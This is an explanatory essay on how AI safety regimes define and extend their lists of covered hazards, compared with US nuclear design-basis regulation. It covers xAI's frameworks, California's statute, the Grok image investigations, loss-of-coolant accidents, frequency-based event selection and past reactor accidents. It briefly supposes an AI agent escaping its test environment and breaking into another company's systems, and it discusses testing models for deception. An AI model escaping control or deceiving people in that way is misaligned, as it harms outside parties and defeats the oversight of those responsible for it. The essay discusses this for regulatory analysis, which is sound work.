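# How an AI safety regime should define and extend its list of covered hazards

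## What does it mean for a safety regime to cover a hazard?

A safety regime is the set of laws, regulations and published commitments that oblige the operator of a dangerous technology to prevent serious harm from it. No operator can guard against everything that might go wrong, so a regime has to specify its covered hazards, the ones the operator must assess and guard against. American nuclear regulators began to prescribe such a list for reactors in the 1960s. The lists for artificial intelligence are only a few years old, and most apply to frontier AI developers, the companies whose general-purpose models match or exceed the most capable ones of the day.

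A regulator can fix the list of hazards in advance, so that developers know exactly what they have to do, or it can require developers to look for dangers that nobody has named. The choice matters most when harm occurs in a way the list doesn't cover, as it did with xAI's chatbot, Grok.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does at each level of risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, lists twelve such policies and traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023. xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December 2025. It deals with two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, concentrating under malicious use on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 14 January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI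 over sexualised images of women and children, as Common Sense Media (2026) records in its risk assessment of Grok. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

Nobody was obliged to prevent those images under the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the statute that xAI wrote its framework to satisfy. The definition covers a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. It does not cover a model making a fake nude at a user's request.

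The Commission instead found a duty in the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. As Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, Articles 34 and 35 oblige X, the social network that offers Grok, to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of its services. This duty fell on X as a platform, so the Commission would probably have needed a different legal basis if the same images had come from a stand-alone program.

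### Hazards, scenarios and harms

Safety engineers distinguish between terms that people often use interchangeably, such as "hazard" and "risk". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the definitions in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws is a hazard in this sense. A scenario is one sequence of events by which the hazard causes harm. For example, a company tests an agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision), and the agent escapes the test environment and enters another company's systems. The harm is what people then suffer, such as stolen records or deaths.

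A regulator can write the list at any of these levels, and each leaves different gaps. The hazard "cyberattack" is broad enough to include attacks that nobody has yet imagined, but it doesn't specify whose attacks count. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) defines offensive cybersecurity risk as the risk that malicious actors use its models in cyberattacks. This definition leaves out an agent that breaks into another company during a test with no malicious actor behind it. xAI lists loss of control separately and describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The break-in arguably might not belong there either if the testers could have switched the agent off at any moment.

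The entry "an agent under test enters an outside company's systems" would settle that argument. A developer can try to provoke the event and report the result, and an inspector can check the report. But the entry is narrow. If the same agent does the same thing a week after release, or wrecks its own developer's systems, that scenario needs another entry, and the list of scenarios has no natural end. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that engineers of critical systems usually handle this problem by choosing justified worst cases that bound all the rest, such as the biggest projectile that could hit a reactor building or the largest credible tsunami. They caution that enumerating a set of events with adequate coverage may be difficult for AI applications.

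A regime that lists a harm, such as "more than 50 deaths", covers it whatever the cause, including causes nobody foresaw. But a developer cannot test for 50 deaths directly. Its staff have to work back to the hazards and scenarios that might cause them, so the developer ends up writing those lists itself. A threshold also excludes any harm below it. Feakins and colleagues raise this problem for goal misspecification, in which the goal developers give a system differs from what they want of it. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only once it causes billions of dollars of damage and, if so, who decides. Small harms can also add up to large ones, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale.

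California's definition tests both how the harm happens and how large it is. An event counts only if it happens through one of the listed routes and contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. An unsupervised break-in by an AI agent meets the route test but fails the size test unless the harm reaches one of those thresholds. Grok's images fail the route test, and they would probably fail the size test too, because the injury was spread over many victims and separate requests.

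Any of these lists is harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a reactor, which has one purpose and one site. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this is because hazards lie in the environment where people use a system. The US Federal Aviation Administration accordingly certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific aircraft. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of the settings where people will use it. One response is to assume the worst about all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby interpret the Seoul Commitments, the pledges that AI companies made at a summit in 2024, as doing this, but object that nobody has explained how the particular worst cases were chosen.

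Their evidence from aviation suggests that the list of hazards deserves at least as much care as the safeguards. They know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to build the system to its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to the earlier step, in which engineers check that the requirements deal with every hazard. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor.

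### Inside and beyond the design basis

Nuclear regulation has settled terms for which hazards are on the list and which are off it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines the design basis as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, according to established criteria, so that the facility can withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, reproduces the equivalent American definition, which adds that design bases include both the functions a piece of equipment must perform and the specific values, or ranges of values, that set the bounds of the design. A design basis for flooding therefore needs a water level, because a plant with floods on its list can still be defenceless against one that rises a metre higher than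 the designers assumed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines a *Design-basis accident* in its glossary as a postulated accident that a facility must withstand without losing the structures and equipment that protect public health and safety. The NRC's *Design-basis phenomena* applies the same requirement to earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes and floods. Its *Beyond design-basis accidents* applies that term to sequences of events that could happen but that designers did not take fully into account, because they seemed too improbable. Analysts still study these sequences to learn what the design can withstand.

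An event is thus "beyond design basis" if the designer was not required to consider it. Such an event can still be physically possible, well understood and the subject of a regulation. Station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, is all of these. The NRC had foreseen station blackout by the mid-1980s, when it issued a rule on the subject. Yet it was still outside the design basis in 2011, when the NRC's *Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century* reviewed American regulation after the Fukushima accident.

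The task force called the phrase "beyond design basis" vague, sometimes misused and often misunderstood. Regulators apply it to some legal requirements that shape how engineers design reactors, although "beyond" suggests that these fall outside the design. They also apply it to matters that are not requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby divide events outside the design basis into known threats, which engineers consider incredible or ignore for some other reason, and "black swans", which are unknown. The NRC's definition fits only the known threats, since nobody can judge an event too unlikely without having thought of it. An operator who calls an accident "beyond design basis" has therefore not explained whether anyone foresaw it.

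The public can also make the opposite mistake and take the design basis as a promise. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the Design-Basis Event* compares the design basis with levees built for the "100-year storm". That standard means a one per cent chance of flooding every year, but people settle behind the levee believing it will hold for a century. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 26 per cent.

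### What coverage obliges people to do

When a regime covers a hazard, the developer or operator has to assess how the harm could come about, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The assessment then has to meet some standard of proof. In several industries the operator presents it as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Bloomfield and Rushby want such a case to support separate judgments of how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. For example, a claim that a critical failure has a probability below one in a billion per hour is of little use if the assessor has only weak grounds for believing it.

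The next step is to choose safeguards and decide how much protection is enough. British safety law generally requires that the risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that the person who owns the risk may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. For American reactors, the answer has depended on whether an event falls within the design basis. The NRC has often treated protection against design-basis events as the "adequate protection" owed to the public. It has typically imposed requirements for events beyond the design basis only when they brought a substantial gain in safety that justified the cost.

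Coverage also affects how closely regulators inspect. The 2011 task force found that the NRC's inspectors and licensing staff gave less attention to requirements beyond the design basis, and little to the industry's voluntary measures, because there were no requirements to inspect against. A hazard can also be only partly covered. Plants had to comply with the station blackout rule, but the NRC's main quality assurance criteria did not apply to the equipment they used to comply.

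The standards in a single AI framework can be just as uneven. In its December 2025 document, xAI said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. For cyberattacks it set no figure and relied on training its models to refuse, because outside assessors had found them less able than a human professional. For deception, which it treats as a warning sign for loss of control, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI planned to add further thresholds, but a reader who knew only that the framework covered deception would know very little about the standard it applied.

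Coverage also creates duties that a company can be held liable for breaching. The European Commission's announcement of the Grok case, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), describes a duty to send the Commission a risk assessment before deploying functions with a critical impact on the platform's risks. X could be in breach of that duty even if nobody had made a harmful image. Without such a duty, an enforcer has to wait for the damage and may then find that no general law applies to it.

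### Closed lists and open duties

A closed list limits a developer's duty to the hazards it names, so whoever has the power to amend the list is responsible for noticing what is missing. An open duty requires the developer to look for and address serious hazards, whether or not anyone has named them. Under an open duty, the dispute after an accident is about what a competent search would have found.

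California's definition of catastrophic risk is a closed list of routes to harm. The Digital Services Act is closer to an open duty, though not a fully open one. In the Grok case, the European Commission cites several kinds of systemic risk, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and damage to mental well-being. These are mostly harms rather than routes, and the act leaves the platform to work out which of its functions might cause them. The Commission could therefore apply the act to an image generator without waiting for legislators to list image generators.

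Legislators repair a closed list by amending it. In July 2026 the European Union added two prohibitions to its AI Act, against AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2026, which is more than ten months after the Commission opened its case. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not contain them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, first introduced the ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament put forward an equivalent one.

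Some texts appear open to new hazards but don't require anyone to search for them. In its June 2026 framework, xAI added harmful manipulation to the risks it assesses and wrote that it "may identify and assess other risks". The word "may" makes this optional, so xAI could choose not to look further and still comply with its framework.

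## How does nuclear regulation choose its design-basis events?

American reactor regulation relies mainly on a list of events but also imposes a duty to look beyond it. Engineers postulate a manageable number of severe events, and licence applicants have to show by calculation that the reactor would survive each one. For decades regulators and engineers chose these events mainly by judgment. Under rules the NRC adopted in 2026, applicants can choose most of them by estimating how often each would occur.

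The older approach is deterministic. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), deterministic regulations assess safety without considering how probable an event is, whereas risk-informed regulations evaluate both probability and consequences. For example, a deterministic analyst assumes that a pipe breaks and works out whether the plant could withstand it, while a risk-informed analyst also estimates how often pipes break.

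### The legal definitions

The NRC's rules are in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 50.2 defines design bases as functions and values. Engineers can use this definition to write down a design basis once someone has chosen the events, but not to choose the events.

Section 50.49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants*, defines "design basis events". The term covers normal operation, including "anticipated operational occurrences", which are mishaps that engineers expect at least once in a plant's life. It also covers the accidents, external events and natural phenomena "for which the plant must be designed" so that it can still keep the boundary around the coolant intact, shut the reactor down safely, and prevent or limit serious radiation exposure off the site. This definition is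 circular as a guide to selection, because an event belongs on the list if the plant must be designed for it.

In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a July 2026 proposal to rewrite many of its reactor rules, the NRC acknowledged that section 50.2 neither defines "design basis events" nor gives criteria for selecting them. The section uses the phrase to determine which equipment is "safety-related" and so needs the strictest quality controls. In practice, applicants and NRC staff have taken the list of events from chapter 15 of the Standard Review Plan, the staff's manual for reviewing applications. The NRC thinks this worked for large water-cooled reactors like the existing ones, but the list can fit other designs poorly.

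*General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Appendix A to Part 50 in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out what a plant must be able to do. Each applicant must propose principal design criteria for its plant, and the appendix sets the minimum for water-cooled reactors and offers guidance for other types. For example, according to the NRC's summary, Criterion 35 requires an emergency cooling system that removes heat from the core after a loss of coolant, preventing damage that could interfere with cooling.

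The appendix also makes applicants responsible for safety matters that its criteria don't cover. As of August 2026, its introduction still described the criteria as "not yet complete" and named several matters that the NRC had not suitably defined, including the possibility that duplicate pieces of equipment fail together for a common reason. The omission of these matters "does not relieve any applicant" from considering them, and applicants with unusual sites or advanced designs must identify any extra criteria that public safety requires. An applicant therefore cannot defend a dangerous design by saying that the criteria didn't mention the danger. xAI could still use that defence under its own framework, which says that the company "may" assess other risks.

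### From initiating event to acceptance test

Engineers start with a postulated initiating event, a fault or external shock they assume will happen and that could lead to an accident if nothing responded. Examples include a pump stopping, a pipe breaking, a control rod sliding out of the core and the electricity grid failing. In an early draft guide on identifying these events, the NRC calls for a comprehensive set that accounts for every radiological source at the plant, all internal and external hazards, and all operating states.

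The engineers next group the events by their effect on the reactor. Some events drain the coolant, others slow its flow, and others raise the reactor's power. Events in a group generally require the same safety equipment, so the engineers look for the event that demands the most of it, called the bounding case. If the equipment can handle the bounding case, they infer that it can handle the rest of the group.

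Analysts then add one further failure to the bounding case. The General Design Criteria define a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function, together with all the failures that follow from it. If an emergency diesel generator doesn't start and three pumps lose power as a result, that counts as one failure. The rest of the system must still perform the safety function, so a plant that needs one pump must have at least two.

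The single-failure assumption doesn't depend on how likely a failure is. An analyst has to assume the failure of a component that almost never breaks, but doesn't have to assume a second, unrelated failure, no matter how often the components break. For fluid systems, the NRC's definition also doesn't settle when an analyst must consider the failure of a passive component, one that works without moving, such as a length of pipe. It describes those conditions as "under development."

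The last step is to compare the calculated outcome with acceptance criteria the regulator has already set, which are stricter for common events than for rare ones. Nourbakhsh explains in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* that a plant should come through an anticipated occurrence with no fuel damage and return to operation. In a design-basis accident, regulators accept limited fuel damage as long as off-site consequences stay within limits. Nourbakhsh, who advised the NRC's independent safety committee but wrote in his own name, observes that the deterministic method still involved judgments of probability, because people left out accidents that seemed too unlikely without quantifying how unlikely they were.

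### The large loss-of-coolant accident

A water-cooled reactor holds its fuel in thin metal tubes, called cladding, and circulates water past them to carry away the heat. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops. If the water escapes, the cladding gets hotter and begins to react with steam. The reaction releases more heat, makes the cladding brittle and produces hydrogen, which can explode.

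Section 50.46 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, requires an emergency cooling system that can cope with pipe breaks up to the "double-ended rupture" of the largest pipe in the reactor coolant system. In such a rupture, the pipe breaks right across and water pours out of both ends.

Imagine a plant with two sets of emergency pumps, each with its own diesel generator. The analyst assumes that the largest pipe breaks. Criterion 17 of the General Design Criteria requires the plant's own power supply to be sufficient without the grid, so the analyst also assumes that the grid is down. The single failure might then be a diesel that doesn't start, which disables one set of pumps and leaves the other to refill and cool the core. A computer model of the reactor calculates what happens to the fuel, and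 the result has to meet five criteria:

- The cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C) at any point.
- Oxidation must not consume more than 0.17 times the cladding's original thickness anywhere, which is about 0.1 millimetres for a tube wall of 0.6 millimetres.
- The reaction must not generate more than 0.01 times the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
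- The core must keep a shape that allows water to cool it.
- The system must keep the core's temperature acceptably low for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

If the model gives a peak of 2,050 °F, the imaginary plant passes this test by 150 °F. Suppose the operator later finds that an error in the model made that figure 60 °F too low. The plant still passes, but a change of more than 50 °F counts as significant under section 50.46, so the operator has to report it to the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action.

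Analysts can deal with uncertainty in two ways. They can use a model with the features prescribed in Appendix K to Part 50, or they can model the accident realistically and show a "high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits. Nourbakhsh explains that the older Appendix K method relied on deliberately pessimistic assumptions to make up for poor knowledge of the physics, and that the NRC began allowing realistic models in 1988.

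The numerical limits stand in for something harder to calculate. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026) traces the temperature and oxidation limits to the aim of keeping the core in a shape that water can cool. These limits can become outdated. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), the NRC proposed to revise the criteria because researchers had found new ways in which cladding becomes brittle during a loss of coolant. The existing criteria did not account for these, even though the pipe break had been on the list for decades.

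### When one severe case bounds the others

A pipe can break at any point and to any extent, so nobody can analyse every break. Analysing a large break can cover smaller ones, because a large break drains the reactor fastest. If a system can replace the water in time with one set of pumps out of action, it should also manage a slower leak. This inference is sound if the milder cases make the same demands on the plant to a lesser degree.

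A cooling system that can handle the largest pipe break can't always handle a smaller one. After a small break, the pressure in the reactor can stay too high for low-pressure pumps to push water in. Section 50.46 therefore requires applicants to calculate cooling performance for breaks of enough different sizes and locations, up to the largest, to give assurance that they have found the most severe.

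The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began with a much smaller leak. *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events* (Liu, 2025) recounts how a relief valve stuck open on the pressuriser, the vessel that controls coolant pressure. The operators took the water level there to mean that water covered the core, and they stopped injecting more. Nobody closed a second valve in the same line for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. The large-break calculation addresses the danger that the pumps cannot deliver enough water, so assuming a bigger break would not have revealed that the plant's behaviour could mislead operators into turning the water off.

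A bounding case can also be inadequate because the analyst assumed too few failures. Two diesel generators protect against the loss of one, but the same manufacturing defect or maintenance mistake could disable both. Losing both counts as a single failure if the analyst recognises the shared cause. An analyst who treats the generators as independent will consider the loss of only one and conclude that the design is safe.

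Engineers sometimes worry that designing for an extreme case will require protection of little value. For example, a broken pipe can whip and damage nearby equipment, but Criterion 4 allows an applicant to leave such effects out of the design basis if the NRC accepts an analysis showing that the probability of rupture is extremely low. Engineers may therefore have to design the emergency cooling system for a pipe break that they can disregard when deciding where to put restraints on the pipes. This difference would not be clear from a list that just said "pipe break".

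### Floods, earthquakes and storms

Under Criterion 2 of the General Design Criteria, applicants base the design values for natural events, such as the water level for a flood, on the most severe event in the historical record for the site and its surroundings. They add a margin because the record is short, incomplete and inaccurate. They then combine the effects of the natural event with those of normal operation and accidents, where appropriate.

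Protection depends heavily on the margin added to the worst recorded event, because records are short. Suppose a certain flood level occurs on average once in 10,000 years and the local record goes back 100 years. If the years are independent, the chance that the record contains even one such flood is 1 − 0.9999<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 per cent. The worst recorded flood could easily be far below one that the plant should withstand, and regulators cannot tell from the record alone how far.

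Engineers can instead choose a frequency and estimate the corresponding severity. The NRC reports that it already uses thresholds based on data for high winds, flooding and earthquakes. Liu notes that the frequency of a design-basis tornado can be as low as 10<sup>−7</sup> a year, or once in ten million years. Weather records are far shorter than that, so the estimate depends on a statistical model fitted to a short record, and engineers use their judgment to choose the model instead of the margin.

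Nuclear plants are designed for two levels of earthquake ground motion. Safety equipment must keep working through the stronger one, called the safe shutdown earthquake. The plant's other essential features must remain fit for continued operation through the weaker one, called the operating basis earthquake. Under the older rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, an applicant who sets the weaker motion at more than one-third of the stronger must justify it with additional analysis.

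### Selecting events by frequency

Probabilistic risk assessment replaces the handful of preset accidents with a systematic list of possible accident sequences. Analysts start with an initiating event and estimate how often it occurs. They then trace the plant's response, branching the sequence wherever a system or an operator could succeed or fail, and assign each branch a probability. They multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path to get the frequency of that sequence, then calculate its consequences separately.

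According to Nourbakhsh, risk assessment differs from the deterministic method mainly in which accident sequences the analysts examine. Deterministic analysis considers predefined accidents with single failures in the active safety systems. A risk assessment considers all logical combinations of success and failure, including those of equipment that is not safety-related, so it can reveal that two ordinary failures together are more dangerous than a large pipe break. Although it covers many more sequences, it builds them from initiating events that somebody had to think of. Nourbakhsh acknowledges that it is still incomplete, because analysts leave out contributors to risk that they have no method for modelling or that nobody knows about. He gives the influence of an organisation's performance as an example of something that risk assessments could not explicitly model.

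A regulator can then sort the sequences into frequency bands. Liu gives the boundaries that Canada's regulator uses, in events per reactor per year. Anything more frequent than 10<sup>−2</sup>, or once in 100 years, is an anticipated operational occurrence. Design-basis accidents lie between 10<sup>−2</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>. Rarer events are beyond the design basis, but designers must still address some of them, called design extension conditions, under more relaxed criteria.

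Three invented sequences show how sensitive the sorting can be:

| Invented sequence | First estimate, per year | Change in one assumption | Revised estimate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooling pump stops (0.2 a year) and its backup fails to start (4%) | 8 × 10<sup>−3</sup>: design-basis accident | The backup fails 6% of the time | 1.2 × 10<sup>−2</sup>: anticipated occurrence |
| A small pipe breaks (0.001 a year) and emergency injection fails (1 in 80) | 1.25 × 10<sup>−5</sup>: design-basis accident | Injection fails 1 time in 125 | 8 × 10<sup>−6</sup>: beyond design basis |
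| The grid fails (0.05 a year) and both diesels fail (1% each, independently) | 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>: beyond design basis | In 5% of a diesel's failures, the cause also disables the other | 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>: design-basis accident |

In the second sequence, the estimated frequency falls by about a third and the accident drops out of the design basis. Engineers have few observations of equipment that fails once in 100 attempts, so two competent analysts could easily differ by that much. An applicant has a reason to prefer the lower figure if using it would save money.

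The estimate for the third sequence changes most, although each diesel is as reliable as before. If the diesels fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. With the shared cause, it is roughly 0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)<sup>2</sup>, or about 6 in 10,000. The first estimate would also have fallen on the other side of the threshold under a different convention. Nourbakhsh reports that people have interpreted "credible" events as those more frequent than 10<sup>−6</sup> a year, a threshold ten times lower than the Canadian one.

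An analyst can even move a sequence into a different band without changing any estimate, by splitting it in two. If the small breaks in the second sequence are equally likely in two pipes, counting each pipe separately gives two sequences of 6.25 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. Both are beyond the design basis, though the plant is no safer. In a 2007 report that Nourbakhsh describes, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found that a curve adding up the contributions of all sequences limits risk better than one that tests each sequence separately. Bands are useful for deciding how to analyse an event, but a regulator who wants to limit the total danger needs to add up the risk from all sequences.

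### Licensing-basis events under Part 53

The NRC has now written selection by frequency into a full set of licensing rules, Part 53 of title 10. The agency affirmed the final rule on 25 March 2026 as a voluntary alternative to the existing ones (Campbell 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*). The rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 30 March.

Part 53 uses a broader term than "design-basis event". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for this part describe licensing-basis events as the event sequences considered in designing and licensing the plant. They include anticipated, unlikely and very unlikely sequences, plus design-basis accidents. Anticipated sequences are expected at least once in the plant's life, unlikely ones are "infrequent rather than rare", and very unlikely ones are rare. The definitions contain no numerical boundaries, so applicants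 have to justify their own to the NRC, and the table above shows how much can depend on them.

Section 53.240, *Licensing-basis events*, requires the chosen events to cover appropriate combinations of equipment malfunctions, human errors, hazards inside the facility and external hazards. Human error is therefore included from the start, unlike in the large-break calculation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design and Analysis Requirements* requires applicants to find these combinations using a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or both. Applicants must also protect safety-related equipment against hazards from nearby constructions such as dams, transport routes and military or industrial sites. The operator must update the risk evaluation at least every five years until the plant permanently shuts down.

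This system still uses design-basis accidents, and applicants must analyse at least one. They must select accidents that could exceed the dose limits if nothing stopped them, and analyse each one deterministically until the plant is stable and safe. The analysis must be conservative and may rely only on safety-related equipment and on human actions that the rules address. But the requirement does not specify a particular accident, such as the rupture of the largest pipe, or oblige applicants to assume a single failure.

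Section 53.210, *Safety criteria for design-basis accidents*, sets the main dose limit. A person anywhere on the boundary of the exclusion area, the zone around the reactor that the licensee controls, must not receive more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts) in any two-hour period after the release begins. A separate criterion protects people at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone.

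Section 53.220, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, gives no dose figure. It requires the applicant to show that measures of overall risk meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC. Campbell notes that applicants propose both the measures and the objectives. When applicants estimate how often these event sequences occur, they account for the expected response of all the plant's equipment, including equipment that is not safety-related.

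An applicant may thus study the same initiating event twice. In the realistic analysis, an ordinary pump might make serious damage to the reactor very unlikely. In the deterministic analysis, the safety-related equipment has to be enough without that pump. The deterministic analysis protects against mistakes in the realistic one. If the applicant has overestimated the pump's reliability, the estimated frequency of serious damage is too low, but the plant still has safety-related equipment that can stop the accident.

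### Frequency thresholds for the older rules

The NRC wants to bring frequency into the older licensing rules too. Its July 2026 proposal would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in section 50.2, and an accompanying draft guide would set thresholds for telling them apart. In May 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to focus its safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the commissioners would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

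The draft guide would sort events mainly by how often the initiating event occurs, along with some qualitative criteria. The NRC chose this measure because estimating the frequency of whole sequences would typically take a full risk assessment, which Part 50 does not currently require. However, the measure leaves out how likely the later failures are. In the third invented sequence, the grid fails every 20 years, which is often enough for the design basis by any standard in this section, but we can't tell from that how often both diesels then fail. The NRC already has a separate regulation for that combination, known as station blackout, and the proposal would keep it. A dangerous combination that no regulation covers could still be overlooked.

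The proposal could also shorten the list. The NRC expects that applicants who adopt the new definitions could stop considering some events that no regulation specifically addresses, if those events prove not to be credible. The proposal would also delete Criterion 28's requirement to evaluate the ejection or dropping of a control rod, and let applicants propose a different design-basis accident for the systems that control the reactor's power.

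## How have new events been added to the nuclear list?

The NRC has usually dealt with a newly recognised danger by writing a separate regulation for it. Its post-Fukushima task force (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011) found in *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* that the agency had kept adding requirements since the 1980s without changing the list of design-basis events. Five of these requirements dealt with fire, failure to shut down, hydrogen explosions, station blackout and the loss of large areas of a plant.

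### Fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam that sealed the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. Operators had to improvise to keep the core under water.

The plant had duplicate safety systems, as the single-failure assumption requires, but a single fire could reach the cables of both. Criterion 3 of the General Design Criteria had required designers to minimise the probability and effects of fires since 1971, but it did not specify how far apart the cables should be.

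The NRC supplied that detail in Appendix R to Part 50, published on 19 November 1980 for plants licensed before 1979. One set of the equipment needed for shutdown must remain undamaged in a fire. Outside the containment, the operator can separate duplicate sets with a three-hour fire barrier. If the area has detectors and automatic sprinklers, the operator can instead use a one-hour barrier or keep the sets 20 feet (about 6 metres) apart with nothing combustible in between.

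Appendix R doesn't define a design-basis fire of a given size, so fire protection can count as beyond design basis, according to Miller and colleagues. The rule also depended on fire barriers working. In 1992, a widely used barrier material called Thermo-Lag failed fire tests, so some plants had less protection than their operators had claimed.

### Three Mile Island and the small leak

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, commissioned the first probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. The NRC published it in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400. Its analysts ranked accidents by frequency and consequences, whether or not regulators had classed them as design-basis events.

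The study estimated that a pipe break more than 6 inches wide would happen about once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and a break of half an inch to 2 inches about once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling can fail after either, so small breaks contributed more than large ones to the estimated chance of a core melting. Human error was also a major contributor.

The NRC had reasons to be cautious about the Reactor Safety Study. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the study's method but concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979.

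The accident at Three Mile Island followed on 28 March, when a relief valve stuck open and operators misread the water level. Much the same thing had happened on 24 September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. There, too, a relief valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was at only 9 per cent of full power and they closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. The NRC and the manufacturer had a risk study and a real example of the danger before the accident, but the warning did not reach the Three Mile Island operators.

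The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, in *The Need for Change* (1979), blamed part of this on regulators' attention to large breaks. A large break develops so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it, but a small one can develop over hours, and its outcome depends much more on what people do.

The NRC commissioned its own inquiry, which produced the Rogovin report of 1980. According to Miller and colleagues, the report recommended a wider range of design-basis accidents, much heavier use of quantitative risk analysis and, in selected cases, features to limit the damage from severe accidents. The NRC then required about 120 actions per plant, some within the design basis and some beyond it. It also encouraged operators to search their plants for vulnerabilities using risk assessment and to write guidelines for managing severe accidents, but did not require either.

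The task force reports that the NRC adopted some of the 120 actions as general improvements without a structured review, then removed them after finding that they brought no substantial safety benefit.

### Hydrogen

Three Mile Island also showed that regulators can list a hazard but greatly underestimate its size. In October 1978, five months before the accident, the NRC adopted section 50.44, which required plants to control the hydrogen from a design-basis loss of coolant. The emergency cooling rules allowed for only 1 per cent of the cladding to react and produce hydrogen, but about 45 per cent reacted in the accident. Hydrogen burned inside the containment building about ten hours after the leak began, but the building survived.

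The NRC extended section 50.44 in stages, starting with the containments least able to survive a hydrogen burn. On 2 December 1981, it required operators of boiling water reactors with the smallest containments to fill them with nitrogen, because hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen. On 25 January 1985, it required plants with certain other relatively weak containments to cope with the hydrogen released if 75 per cent of the cladding reacted. Many of these plants use igniters, which burn the gas off before it builds up. Large, strong containments like the one at Three Mile Island did not need such systems.

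In 2003 the NRC deleted the original item because it concluded that the hydrogen from a design-basis loss of coolant contributed little to risk. Operators no longer needed equipment to deal with that hydrogen. The NRC kept the controls for much larger quantities, although the accidents that produce them were still beyond the design basis.

### Failure to shut down

When something goes wrong, such as the turbine stopping, a reactor's protection system should drop or drive the control rods into the core and stop the chain reaction. Engineers call this a scram. If the scram fails, the reactor keeps producing heat that the plant can no longer remove, and pressure can rise enough to break the cooling system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* (section 50.62) defines an ATWS as an anticipated operational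 occurrence followed by failure of the part of the protection system that shuts down the reactor.

The design basis already covered the first half of that sequence but not the second, because the protection system had duplicate parts and applicants only had to assume that one of them would fail.

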